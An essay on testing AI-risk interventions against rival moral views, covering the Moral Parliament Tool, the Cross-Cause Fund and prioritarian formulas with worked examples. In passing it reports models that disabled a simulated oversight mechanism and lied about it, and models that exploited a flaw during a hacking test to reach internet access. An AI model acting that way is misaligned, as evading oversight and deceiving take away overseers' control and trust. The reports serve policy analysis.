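# Justice, priority to the worst off and relational ethics in the moral testing of AI risk work

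## How AI interventions are tested against rival moral views

The choice of how to spend money and effort on reducing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on ethics. A robustness screen tests whether an intervention looks good, or ranks high, on several rival moral views, not only the funder's. Critics say these screens include mostly forms of utilitarianism and give little weight to distributive justice (who ought to get what share of benefits and burdens), priority to the worst off, unjust social structures, and care for particular people.

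Like private funders, regulators and national safety institutes must divide limited resources among several AI risks, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes. The Korea AI Safety Institute includes loss of control over AI in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

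### Existential risk from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes futures in which people survive, for instance under a permanent worldwide tyranny or after a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Everyday usage is looser. People in the industry trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, but some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Philosophers haven't settled on a definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys competing definitions and asks, among other things, whether to speak of a loss of expected value or a loss of potential. These differences matter because someone who counts only extinction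 will see work against an AI-backed dictatorship as a separate cause, and anyone who defines catastrophe by lost value needs a moral view to say how much is at stake.

The most discussed route to such a catastrophe is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would have to be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where it has the chance. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

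In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. By July OpenAI was describing a breach that its own models had carried out during an internal test of hacking skills. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access, and identified Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, as a place that might hold solutions to the test. The breach was far from an irreversible loss of control, but it is harder to dismiss than a laboratory demonstration.

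### Four interventions

Four responses to these risks differ enough to pull moral views apart.

In technical work against loss of control, researchers build tests for dangerous capabilities and tendencies in AI systems, look for training methods that give a system the goals its developers intended, and design monitoring for systems that might try to evade it. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a current agenda for this work. It points to experiments on early warning signs, such as whether systems can replicate autonomously, resist shutdown or improve the software scaffolding around them, and acknowledges that assessing the risk still relies much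 more on prediction than on empirical science.

Limits on AI-enabled concentration of power are aimed at people. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. A government, a company or a faction inside either could escape this check by using AI to do these people's work. Possible limits include laws on the state's use of AI for surveillance and policing, outside audits for hidden loyalties in a model, and rules that stop any one official or executive from commanding the most capable systems alone. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed the balance of power between state and society as one of five policy areas that need rethinking. The two proposals that Anthropic released with the essay cover the testing of frontier models and job displacement instead.

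Sharing AI's gains with the poorest means giving money, computing power or useful tools to people who would otherwise get little from the technology. A government could tax AI profits and fund cash transfers in poor countries. A company could subsidise access to its models, or build health and teaching tools in languages that the market neglects. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population already uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to their 2026 report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, calls fair access to computing power and data essential for India and the Global South. Amodei's list also includes tax policy, but he writes mainly about the United States. An American who loses an office job to AI is rarely among the world's poorest people, so a plan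 for displaced American workers is related to this intervention but is not an example of it.

Slowing frontier development means delaying the most capable new systems. Governments could cap the computing power used to train a model, or require developers to halt when a system crosses a danger threshold. Companies and states could also agree on a common pace. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing development. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they do not all agree that it would help. The Decoder reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have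 a plan than panic.

### Why consult more than one moral view

Knowing exactly what each of these interventions would achieve would not settle which to fund. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she may choose the meal. Moral uncertainty is this kind of doubt, about moral questions rather than facts. The book describes it with two quantities. Credence is a person's degree of belief in a moral view, from 0 to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours an option, and can be written as a number if the view permits it.

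They argue that the doubt should be taken seriously for a practical reason, which is that nobody will resolve these questions soon and people have to act now. They also describe a case in which the doubt does no harm. If every moral view in which a person has any credence condemns option A and permits option B, there is a reason not to choose A, whichever view is true. A robust option is the closest a funder can hope to get to that case.

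Some philosophers reject this kind of testing. Their position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls externalism, is that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about other facts, not on her doubts about morality. One argument for it is that if moral beliefs did affect what she ought to do, ignorance of basic morality would be an excuse, which it isn't. The usual answer is that people cannot look up the true principles and must decide with the beliefs they have. A funder has a further answer, because the members of a single charity may hold different moral commitments, as Rethink Priorities observes in its *Moral Parliament Tool*. A board that disagrees still has to spend its budget, even if each member is certain of their own view.

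Robust options may not exist, and any that do may be hard to recognise. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) notes the hope that moral uncertainty would yield robust lessons despite widespread disagreement, but argues that philosophers had so far drawn those lessons too simplistically.

Two families of views are the usual reference points. According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. Preventing extinction has enormous value on this view because the future could contain vastly more people than the present. According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so creating additional happy people is not in itself an improvement. The strictest versions count only people alive now. Extinction would still be a calamity on person-affecting views because it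 would kill everyone, but the size of the lost future would not make it worse.

### The steps of a screen

The Moral Parliament Tool is software in which delegates with different worldviews decide how to divide a sum of money among charitable projects. A worldview is a set of moral commitments and attitudes to risk that the tool treats as a single position. Rethink Priorities describes three stages: pick the worldviews that deserve some credence, work out what each recommends, and combine the recommendations. The middle stage involves two tasks, one philosophical and one mostly empirical, so counting four steps is clearer.

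1. Choose the moral views.
2. State what each view values. In the tool every worldview gets a number between 0 and 1 for each of several things that might matter, such as benefits to people not yet born.
3. Score each intervention. Someone estimates how large its effects would be if it succeeded, what share of them falls under each thing on the list, and how likely it is to fail or backfire. Together with the numbers from step 2, these estimates give the intervention a score on every view.
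4. Combine the scores across views, weighting each view by credence or using one of several voting and bargaining rules.

A small invented case shows the arithmetic, leaving out the chance of failure. Suppose that technical work against loss of control would do 1,000 units of good, of which 95% goes to future people and 5% to people alive now. Sharing AI's gains with the poorest would do 100 units of good, all of it for people alive now. Total utilitarianism gives present and future people a weight of 1 each. A strict person-affecting view gives present people 1 and future people 0. Multiplying through produces these scores:

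| | Total utilitarianism | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work against loss of control | 1,000 | 50 |
| Sharing AI's gains with the poorest | 100 | 100 |

### Good on every view, or near the top on every view

Both options in the table pass a screen for sign but fail a screen for rank. An intervention's sign is positive on a moral view that counts it as good on balance and negative on one that counts it as bad. All four numbers are positive, so both options pass the first screen. To pass a screen for rank, an option must stay near the top of the list on every view, which with only two options means coming first. Neither does, because technical work leads on total utilitarianism and sharing leads on the person-affecting view.

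The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the person-affecting scores were −10 for technical work and −20 for sharing, technical work would rank first on both views but do harm on the person-affecting one. Adding "do nothing" as an option with a score of zero would expose the problem, because it would rank above technical work on that view.

Which screen to use depends on the decision. A legislator voting on a bill needs to know its sign. A funder with a fixed budget needs the ranking, since funding one project leaves less for others. MacAskill and colleagues lean towards the stricter standard. They call an option permissible on a theory only if no available option is more choiceworthy, so doing some good is not enough. The sign test is much easier to pass, and calling an intervention "robust across moral views" does not specify which test it passed.

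A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing the most good with limited resources, tests whether delaying advanced AI to make it safe would be good or bad under different moral views. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* considers three: total utilitarianism with a focus on the far future, the view that what matters most is the survival of the human species, and the view that what matters most is the lives of people who exist now or soon will. Its author concludes that a significant delay seems clearly beneficial only on the second view. A total utilitarian has no special attachment to humans and can also count the well-being of conscious AIs. People alive now would wait longer for any benefits of AI, and some would die waiting. This conclusion is weak, because a delay that is not clearly beneficial is not necessarily harmful, and a different estimate of the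 danger to people now living could reverse the answer on the third view.

### Where a view can lose influence

A moral view can drop out of the result at any of the four steps, but this is easy to see only at the first, where a view that nobody lists has no effect. The forum post acknowledges that its three perspectives are not the only possible ones, and none of them is about how to distribute benefits among people.

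At the second step, a test can include a view by name but leave out most of its content. A screen with a single entry for "justice and equity" cannot distinguish between people who want the worst off to gain most and people who object to anyone living under another's power, though the two groups may disagree about which of the four interventions to fund. Some views are hard to express in numbers at all. Rethink Priorities warns that people who think of morality in terms of duties may care about which acts are permissible rather than how much value each produces. It also found that its team could plausibly represent many worldviews in more than one way.

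How a moral view ranks interventions can depend heavily on the scoring, even though scoring looks like a neutral, factual step. Suppose the invented case also includes a worldview that cares only about justice. If a scorer counts 1% of the benefit of technical work and 5% of the benefit of sharing as gains in justice, technical work gets 10 points and sharing gets 5. The worldview then appears to favour research on AI systems over helping the poorest by two to one. If the scorer instead puts the justice share of sharing at 50%, sharing wins by 50 to 10, although the moral view is the same. Rethink Priorities found a similar sensitivity to assumed size when it multiplied by ten the scale of a hypothetical campaign to raise public awareness of existential threats. Many more worldviews then strongly favoured the campaign.

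Even a view that is fully described and fairly scored can be outweighed when the screen combines its results with those of other views. If each row of the table is averaged by credence, sharing scores 100 whatever the credences are, and technical work scores higher once credence in total utilitarianism passes about 5.3%. A funder who is 94% confident in the person-affecting view would therefore still give the money to technical work, even though it is not the best option on that view. Averaging is only one rule among several, and it assumes that a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the difficulty of such comparisons among the field's central problems, and some philosophers think it has no solution.

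## What existing screens include and leave out

The complaint that these screens neglect justice could mean that they omit egalitarian, care-based or structural views, describe them crudely, or assign them very little credence. A missing view needs to be added, and a crude description needs better categories and probably new data. Raising a low credence requires an ethical argument, since the views may deserve no more. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), for example, argues in *Egalitarianism Is False* that egalitarianism, which values equality for its own sake, and prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, are both very likely wrong.

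Some organisations in the field do study such views. The *GPI research agenda version 2.1*, from the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, lists inequality among its topics, though under a heading shared with economic and population growth. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the effective altruism movement, has an essay on choosing causes under contractualism, the view that morality is about what people can justify to those whom their actions affect. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the same movement, interviewed the philosopher Andreas Mogensen about deontology, a family of views built on duties, which he leans towards. But the interviewer remarked that consequentialist approaches, which judge acts by their results, are "very overrepresented".

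Discussing a view in an essay doesn't give it any influence over how a funder divides its money, though. Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, used to work with three main worldviews: one focused on the long term, one on people in the near term, and one on people and animals in the near term. These differ over when the beneficiaries live and which species they belong to, but none is about how to share benefits among people. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve well-being, argued that Open Philanthropy's commitment to put significant resources behind every worldview it found plausible should lead it to adopt more of them.

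### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool in 2024 as a general aid to charitable giving. It comes with 19 hypothetical projects, from a tuberculosis initiative to support for artists. A worldview in the tool is a set of numbers under five headings:

- Beneficiaries: how much humans and different kinds of animals matter.
- Population: how much it matters whether someone is alive now, will exist soon or will exist only later.
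- Effect type: how adding good things compares with removing or preventing bad ones.
- Value type: how much pleasure and pain, flourishing, and justice and equity each count.
- Risk: how willing the worldview's holder is to gamble on a project that may achieve nothing or do harm.

The list includes justice, so it is wrong to say that justice is missing. There is a much stronger case that the list describes justice crudely, because a single entry has to cover fair shares, past wrongs and domination.

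The other headings can't make up for the missing detail. Effect type separates preventing bad things from adding good ones, regardless of how badly off the recipients are. A worldview that puts most of its weight on preventing bad things would favour treating a rich man's toothache over giving a year of school to a child in extreme poverty, whereas a prioritarian would put the child first. No heading covers the recipient's relationship to the giver, or how the recipient came to be badly off. Care ethics, on which morality starts from relationships, dependence and attention to particular people's needs, therefore has no entry of its own. Structural injustice, the wrongful disadvantage that institutions and ordinary conduct produce together, often with no single culprit, has no entry either.

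The tool can change a moral view that isn't about producing quantities of anything, and its Kantian is an example. Rethink Priorities summarises Kantian morality as obedience to universal rules that require respect for the rights of rational creatures. To fit this under the five headings, the team gives humans full weight and animals none, and makes the Kantian care only about justice and equity. It also makes the Kantian highly averse to risk and much more concerned with preventing bad outcomes than with bringing about good ones.

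A rule against violating rights differs from a wish for fewer violations. If a government could prevent ten wrongful imprisonments by framing one innocent man, anyone who simply wants as much justice as possible would accept the trade, but a Kantian would refuse, however many imprisonments it would prevent. The single entry also puts Kantians in the same category as people who want incomes to be more equal, though a Kantian could consistently hold that a large income gap is no injustice if it arose without violating anyone's rights.

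Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues use better categories in a later version of the tool for healthcare decisions, with separate worldviews for redress and for capabilities (what people are actually able to do and be).

Low credence is harder to check, because users of the tool choose their own credences. The closest thing to an official weighting is a model of the effective altruism community that Rethink Priorities built to demonstrate the tool. In this model, utilitarians hold two thirds of the seats. A quarter of them are negative utilitarians, who value avoiding suffering but not gaining pleasure. The largest blocs are Total Utilitarianism and Total Welfare Consequentialism, which both count present and future individuals equally. The remaining third goes to worldviews further from standard utilitarianism, including Egalitarianism, which has many delegates.

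The team included the delegates to represent effective altruists who focus mainly on the treatment of animals. An animal campaigner may well be an egalitarian about species, but including such people in the model doesn't show whether effective altruists think rich countries owe poor ones a share of AI's profits. So although the size of the bloc makes a supposedly neglected view look well represented, it isn't evidence of support for distributive justice among people.

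The model parliament did have a justice project to vote on, called People for the Just Treatment of Humans. Rethink Priorities publishes the scores that this and other projects receive from Total Welfarist Consequentialism, a worldview concerned with the welfare of all individuals, present or future, human or otherwise. Here are five of the nine:

| Project | Score |
|---|---|
| Lawyers for Chickens | 137.42 |
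| Pandemics No More | 113.46 |
| Tuberculosis Initiative | 53.81 |
| Direct Transfers Everywhere | 14.48 |
| People for the Just Treatment of Humans | 1.65 |

The top project scores about 83 times as high as the justice project. Direct transfers, the closest of the five to sharing AI's gains with the poorest, score about a tenth as high as the top project.

The scores depend on the assumed size of each project's effects, and Rethink Priorities says it chose the default sizes partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order. A low score for justice may therefore reflect what the team expected a welfarist to think. That is reasonable for a teaching tool, which this mainly was, but a funder who treated the ranking as a finding would be relying on the team's intuitions.

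### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities began to allocate real money by a similar method. The Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and divides them among eight specialised funds in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. It distributed more than $700,000 in the first round.

AI safety has one entry among the eight, Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. The model can therefore compare AI safety as a whole with malaria nets or cage-free campaigns, but it can't rank AI interventions against one another, such as technical work to prevent loss of control, limits on concentrated power and a slowdown. The Moral Parliament Tool comes a little closer because users can add their own projects, but they have to supply every number for them. Both tools are for donors choosing between causes. Using either to choose among AI interventions would take a lot of extra work,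 and the result would depend heavily on who did it.

Fourteen worldviews share control of the fund's allocation. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* sets out what they can disagree about. Each has weights for several kinds of effect:

- a year of human life saved;
- a year of life for someone born later;
- a year that a person lives with disability;
- a doubling of one person's income for a year;
- a year of suffering for each kind of animal.

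Each worldview also has probabilities that the various animals matter morally at all, and discounts for six time periods, the last starting 500 years from now. Further settings cover attitude to risk and distrust of extreme estimates. No parameter covers distribution among people, past injustice or relationships.

| Can a worldview give effects more or less weight according to... | Moral Parliament Tool | Cross-Cause Fund |
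|---|---|---|
| the recipient's species? | Yes | Yes |
| when the recipient lives? | Yes | Yes |
| how badly off the recipient is? | Only through "justice and equity" | Only in the way it counts income |
| whether the recipient has suffered a past wrong? | Only through "justice and equity" | No |
| the recipient's relationship to the giver? | No | No |

Counting income in doublings favours the poor. If someone who lives on $500 a year receives another $500, her income doubles. The same sum raises a $50,000 income by 1%, or about 0.014 of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so the model counts the poorer person's gain as roughly 70 times as large. A utilitarian can accept this weighting, because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person's well-being than for a rich person's. Prioritarians also claim that when two people would gain the same amount of well-being, the gain to the worse-off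 person matters more, and the model does not include this extra weight.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, a guide to the questionnaire that lets donors run the model on their own views, gives the formula for scoring each effect of a fund:

score = moral weight × Σₜ (value in period t × discount factor for period t)

In the guide's first example, a human life-year has a moral weight of 1, a year lived with disability 0.8 and an income doubling 0.3. If two funds would each save 1,000 life-years over the next five years, one among people in extreme poverty and the other among well-paid professionals, both score 1,000 with full weight on the near term. No worldview in the model can give the first fund a higher score because its beneficiaries are worse off.

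Adding a fifteenth worldview would not fix this. The model starts from estimates that sort each fund's effects by period and by attitude to risk, and applies moral weights afterwards. Rethink Priorities presents this as an advantage because it can swap in different moral views without rebuilding the estimates. That works for views that disagree about how much chickens or the distant future matter, or about how much risk to accept, but a prioritarian also needs to know who gets the life-years, and the estimates would first have to include that. The omission may matter little in a choice between two global health funds that both serve very poor people. It could matter more in a choice between one of them and an AI fund whose benefits, if it succeeds, would go to rich and poor alike.

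The existing settings can reverse a verdict. One of the guide's examples uses a worldview in which only humans matter and the far future counts. Rethink Priorities changes only the attitude to risk, from neutral to one that mostly disregards the best 2.5% of possible outcomes. The AI fund's score goes from about 1.1 × 10³⁰ to about −2.7 × 10³¹, so a very good investment becomes a harmful one. Most of the fund's expected value came from the few outcomes where everything went well, and when those are mostly disregarded, the chance of doing damage dominates. The score of GiveWell, which funds well-evidenced global health programmes, falls only slightly, from 20,024 to 19,796.

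Results like this support the claim in Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* that beliefs about animals, risk and the predictability of the far future matter at least as much to the allocation as cost-effectiveness does. They can't show whether beliefs about justice matter as much, because the model has no setting for justice.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges on its methodology page that the model doesn't yet include virtue ethics or the capabilities approach, and says it hopes to add both. It describes the model's versions of non-consequentialist theories as proxies for what those theories would recommend, not for their reasoning. The model can represent a deontologist's views about duties only as weights on life-years, animals, dates or risks. In a smaller parliament that Rethink Priorities built to compare four global health charities, worldviews differ only in the weights they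 put on deaths at various ages, ill health, consumption and the suffering of farmed animals.

The proxies may be far from the original theories, as an exchange under the fund's launch announcement shows. A reader objected that the model left out his preferred theory, W. D. Ross's account of prima facie duties. Ross listed several basic duties, including justice and making up for past wrongs, and left it to judgement which should prevail when they conflict. A Rethink Priorities staff member replied that they didn't know the theory but hoped the model could represent it adequately. It is hard to see how it could, since it has no input for two of Ross's duties. Marcus Davis, the organisation's chief executive, wrote in the same discussion that the team hadn't captured everything he considers relevant about moral theories and had to start somewhere.

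Care ethics is absent for a different reason, which is the fund's purpose. The methodology assumes that the goal of giving is to do as much good as possible, and Davis describes his aim as "the impartial good". It is not intended for a donor who thinks she owes more to her own town or to people she has cared for. This is a defensible limit for a fund that sends strangers' money to other strangers. But if an AI intervention does well in such a screen, we can't infer that it would also look good from a standpoint the screen deliberately excludes.

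### Credences and who sets them

The Cross-Cause Fund gives critics' views more credence than they might expect. The reader who asked for Ross's theory put the fund's credence in consequentialism at 60%, which leaves 40% for other theories. Rethink Priorities also says that five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence between them, give no weight to effects more than 100 years away. That is a substantial share for people who doubt that anyone can steer the distant future, and it keeps the value of preventing extinction from dominating the calculation. It does little for justice, however, because a worldview that ignores the distant future can still be indifferent to who gets what in the near term.

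The 40% also means less than it seems to, because credence in a theory gives weight to its claims only if the model can represent them. If an egalitarian worldview had 20% of the credence but the model described outcomes only in life-years and income doublings, the theory receiving that 20% would not be egalitarianism. Until the model describes outcomes better, it makes little sense to argue about the right number for distributive justice in it.

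The allocation at launch gave 46% to animal welfare, according to a reader's comment that Rethink Priorities answered without disputing the figure. The team assumed a budget of $200 million and revises the allocation from time to time. On the *Cross-Cause Fund* home page, Rethink Priorities warns that the split among the catastrophic-risk funds, which include the AI fund, deserves less confidence than the rest because it depends on very uncertain assumptions about how much each risk contributes to the danger of extinction. The organisation explains the large share for animals with reasons a consequentialist would give: their numbers, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks.

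The team at Rethink Priorities sets the worldviews' inputs and credences through research and consultation with experts, not by a public vote. Some inputs are quite informal. At launch, the model cut the estimated value of every fund outside AI safety by 40% to allow for the chance that AI wipes out or transforms whatever those funds achieve. Davis said he arrived at this figure by asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, some of them at AI companies, and then using his own judgement.

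One critic argued that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and had too few people with a special interest in global health. Davis replied that the critic had misidentified the main contributors, that people from every cause accuse the team of favouring the others, and that the way to show bias is to point to a particular wrong number. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that a shrimp counts for too much, since they can find the weight and object to it, but someone who thinks that the model neglects past injustice has no wrong number to point to. Much of the discussion under the announcement was about whether the model should include ants and termites in the soil.

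### What surveys of moral views can show

A community's own opinions are an obvious alternative to a research team's judgement. Rethink Priorities based its model parliament loosely on the 2019 EA Survey, which asked effective altruists which moral view they identified with most. The approximate answers were:

| Moral view | Share |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian consequentialism | 67% |
| Non-utilitarian consequentialism | 12% |
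| Virtue ethics | 8% |
| Deontology | 3.5% |
| Other | 9.5% |

The two kinds of consequentialism total 79%, compared with the 60% reported for the Cross-Cause Fund. By this measure, the fund is less consequentialist than the community around it was in 2019.

The survey is seven years old, and its respondents belonged to a movement with many causes and weren't chosen for working on AI risk, so it can't establish what AI safety researchers or AI funders believe today. Even for 2019, it provides little information about the views that critics call neglected. A prioritarian who judges acts by their results might have chosen "non-utilitarian consequentialism", and a care ethicist might have chosen "virtue ethics" or "other". The totals don't show how many people did so.

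Asking people which view they identify with most also hides their doubts, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges. Suppose every respondent had 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in egalitarianism. They would all choose utilitarianism, so a parliament with seats in proportion to the survey answers would give egalitarianism no seats, even though every respondent took it seriously.

A moral view is not more likely to be true because effective altruists like it. The movement attracts people who want to do the most good per dollar, an idea that appeals to consequentialists, so we would expect it to have a high share of them whether or not consequentialism is correct. A foundation that wants to know which AI work is best therefore can't settle its credences by polling its peers. Popularity does matter for legitimacy. A charity that spends its members' money has a reason to give weight to what they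 believe, even if they are mistaken, but a government that taxes everyone would have to poll a far wider group than effective altruists.

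## Priority to the worst off

Prioritarians believe that a year of life matters more when it goes to someone who has had little. The Cross-Cause Fund's model has no setting for this view. It is probably the easiest of the neglected views to add to a screen, because prioritarians have a formula for it. The formula's effect on the assessment of extinction risk work is harder to guess, because most of the people at stake don't exist yet.

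### Parfit's case

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), a lecture he gave in 1991, the philosopher Derek Parfit starts from a family that Thomas Nagel imagined. One child is healthy and the other has a painful disability. The family could live in a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or in the city, where the disabled child could get special treatment. The treatment would help him less than the suburb would help his sibling. Parfit puts the healthy child's level of well-being at 25 in the suburb and 20 in the city, and the disabled child's at 9 in the suburb and 10 in the city.

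A utilitarian would choose the suburb because its total is higher, 34 to 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this. He called the choice of the city egalitarian. Parfit noticed that someone could choose the city without caring about equality. They might hold what he named the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

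He draws an analogy with people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a badly off person's claim to help comes from how low her own well-being is, and it would be just as strong if everyone else were equally badly off.

The levels measure benefits, not money, so the priority applies in addition to any allowance for the fact that the same sum benefits poor people more. Parfit describes this priority as the diminishing marginal moral importance of well-being, which, unlike the diminishing usefulness of money, has no exceptions.

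A large enough benefit to the better off can outweigh a small one to the worse off, so the priority is not absolute. Parfit leaves the exact trade-off to judgement. Someone who accepts the view can also accept other moral principles. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) points out that the earlier writers he had cited as holding versions of the view accepted other principles too.

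### The formula

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) has the standard mathematical version. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the lifetime well-being of each person, the value of an outcome is

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. "Increasing" means that more well-being always counts for more. "Concave" means that each further unit adds less than the one before. Utilitarianism is the case where g(w) is simply w.

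The square root is a convenient choice of g. If two people are at levels 16 and 2, moving 7 units from the first to the second leaves both at 9. The total stays at 18, so a utilitarian is indifferent, but the prioritarian value rises from 4 + 1.41 = 5.41 to 3 + 3 = 6. Prioritarians differ from utilitarians in approving of every such transfer.

Prioritarianism is a family of views, one for each g, and they can recommend different choices. Nagel's parents would still move to the suburb if they used the square root, which gives 8 for the suburb and 7.63 for the city. A much steeper function, g(w) = −1/w, narrowly favours the city, with −0.150 for the city and −0.151 for the suburb. So anyone who shares Nagel's reaction to Parfit's numbers has to give the worse off much more priority than the square root does.

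### When the number of people varies

The comparisons so far are between outcomes that contain the same people. Extinction changes who exists, and Parfit wrote in 2012 that the Priority View does not apply to such cases and that we need other principles for them. A prioritarian who follows him can still use the view to assess what extinction would do to people alive now, but not the value of future generations.

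Others have extended the formula. The total version adds up g(w) for everyone who ever lives, with g set so that a life at level 0 contributes nothing. An average version divides that sum by the number of people. A critical-level version sets a level of lifetime well-being, *l*, above which adding a person makes the world better. Each person contributes g(w) − g(*l*), so a new life below *l* makes the world worse even if the person living it is glad to be alive.

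Subtracting g(*l*) makes no difference while the population stays fixed, because it takes the same amount from both sides of every comparison. When one option contains more people than the other, the subtraction can change which one ranks higher. Thinking about Nagel's children can therefore help us choose the shape of g, but not the value of *l*.

### An invented choice between two options

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two options. Option X cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, and extinction would prevent 10 billion future lives at level 64. Option Y lifts 40,000 people alive now from level 1 to level 16.

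X saves 10,000 future lives in expectation (10 billion divided by a million). A utilitarian values each of these lives at 64, so X is worth 640,000 and Y is worth 600,000 (40,000 × 15). With the square root, a life at 64 counts as 8 and a rise from 1 to 16 counts as 3 (4 − 1). X is then worth 80,000 and Y 120,000, so Y ranks higher.

| Moral view | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 640,000 | 600,000 |
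| Total prioritarianism | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| The same, with 100 times as many future lives | 8,000,000 | 120,000 |
| Prioritarianism with a critical level of 25 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Prioritarianism with a critical level of 81 | −10,000 | 120,000 |

Concavity reduced the value of X relative to Y by a factor of 1.6, from 1.07 times as much to 0.67 times as much. That factor depends on the levels 64, 1 and 16 and on the shape of g, but not on the number of future people, so a large enough future population always outweighs it. In the third row, with 100 times as many lives, X is worth 67 times as much as Y.

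A steeper g gives a larger factor, but the factor is still fixed. With g(w) = −1/w and a critical level of 25, it is 100. The critical level must be positive because this function has no finite value at zero. Y then beats X by about 154 to 1, and still beats it if the future holds 100 times as many people, but X beats Y if the future holds 1,000 times as many.

The last two rows of the table work differently. A critical level of 25 takes 5 points from each future life but doesn't change Y's score, since Y creates nobody. A critical level of 81 takes 9 points from lives worth 8, so preventing extinction counts as harmful, and more harmful the more people the future would hold. This result comes from the critical level rather than from priority to the worst off, since a utilitarian who adopted the same level would score X at −170,000.

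How a view treats people who may never exist determines the scale of X and whether X is good at all. Adding "prioritarianism" to a screen as one more worldview therefore leaves this larger question open.

### Where to apply the priority when outcomes are risky

X is a gamble, and prioritarians disagree about how to score gambles. Ex post prioritarianism, which the table uses, applies g to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, then averages over outcomes by probability. Ex ante prioritarianism applies g to each person's expected well-being.

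The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between the ex ante and ex post rules with a coin toss that leaves either Carlie at 80 and Dave at 20, or the reverse. Each has an expected value of 50, so the ex ante rule rates the toss as good as giving each 50 for certain. The ex post rule rates it worse because one of them is sure to end up at 20.

The ex ante rule gives strange results for extinction. It assumes that each of the 10 billion future people already has an expected level of well-being, which is doubtful when they may never exist. If we accept this assumption and count non-existence as level 0, the value of X depends on how likely humanity is to survive without it. If survival without X is nearly certain, X is worth about 40,000. If the chance is one in a hundred, X is worth about 400,000, because the rule then treats the future people as very badly off in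 expectation. X overtakes Y once the chance falls below about 11%. Few people who care about the poor would think they meant this, and the ex post rule seems better for comparing options like these.

### What extinction means for people alive now

The example leaves out the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Cutting the risk by one in a million also saves 8,000 of them in expectation. No critical level applies to them, because they exist whatever the funder does.

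An early death makes a life go worse as a whole. Parfit treats someone who lives only to 40 as at a lower absolute level than someone who lives longer, so prioritarians have an extra reason to save the young. Suppose a ten-year-old has had 9 units of well-being and a sixty-year-old 49, and each would reach 64 if they survived. The child would gain 55 units and the older person 15, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. On the square-root scale, the ratio rises to 5 to 1.

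The formula can rank a poor child's rescue below the richer child's. A poor child at level 4 who would reach only 16 gains 12 units from surviving, which is 2 on the square-root scale. Each of her units counts for nearly twice as much as the richer child's, but she has far fewer to gain. Many people will find this ranking ugly. If she could also escape poverty and reach 64 like the richer child, her gain would be 6 on the square-root scale and the formula would rank her first.

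To see how much present people matter to the comparison, suppose that each of the 8 billion would reach level 49, but only 25 if extinction came soon. Saving 8,000 of them in expectation is worth 8,000 × (7 − 5) = 16,000. On the total view, this raises X from 80,000 to 96,000, which is still less than Y. With a critical level of 81, it raises X from −10,000 to 6,000, so preventing extinction becomes good. Present deaths can therefore determine whether X is positive when there are few future lives, but not when there are 100 times as many, because X then starts at −1,000,000.

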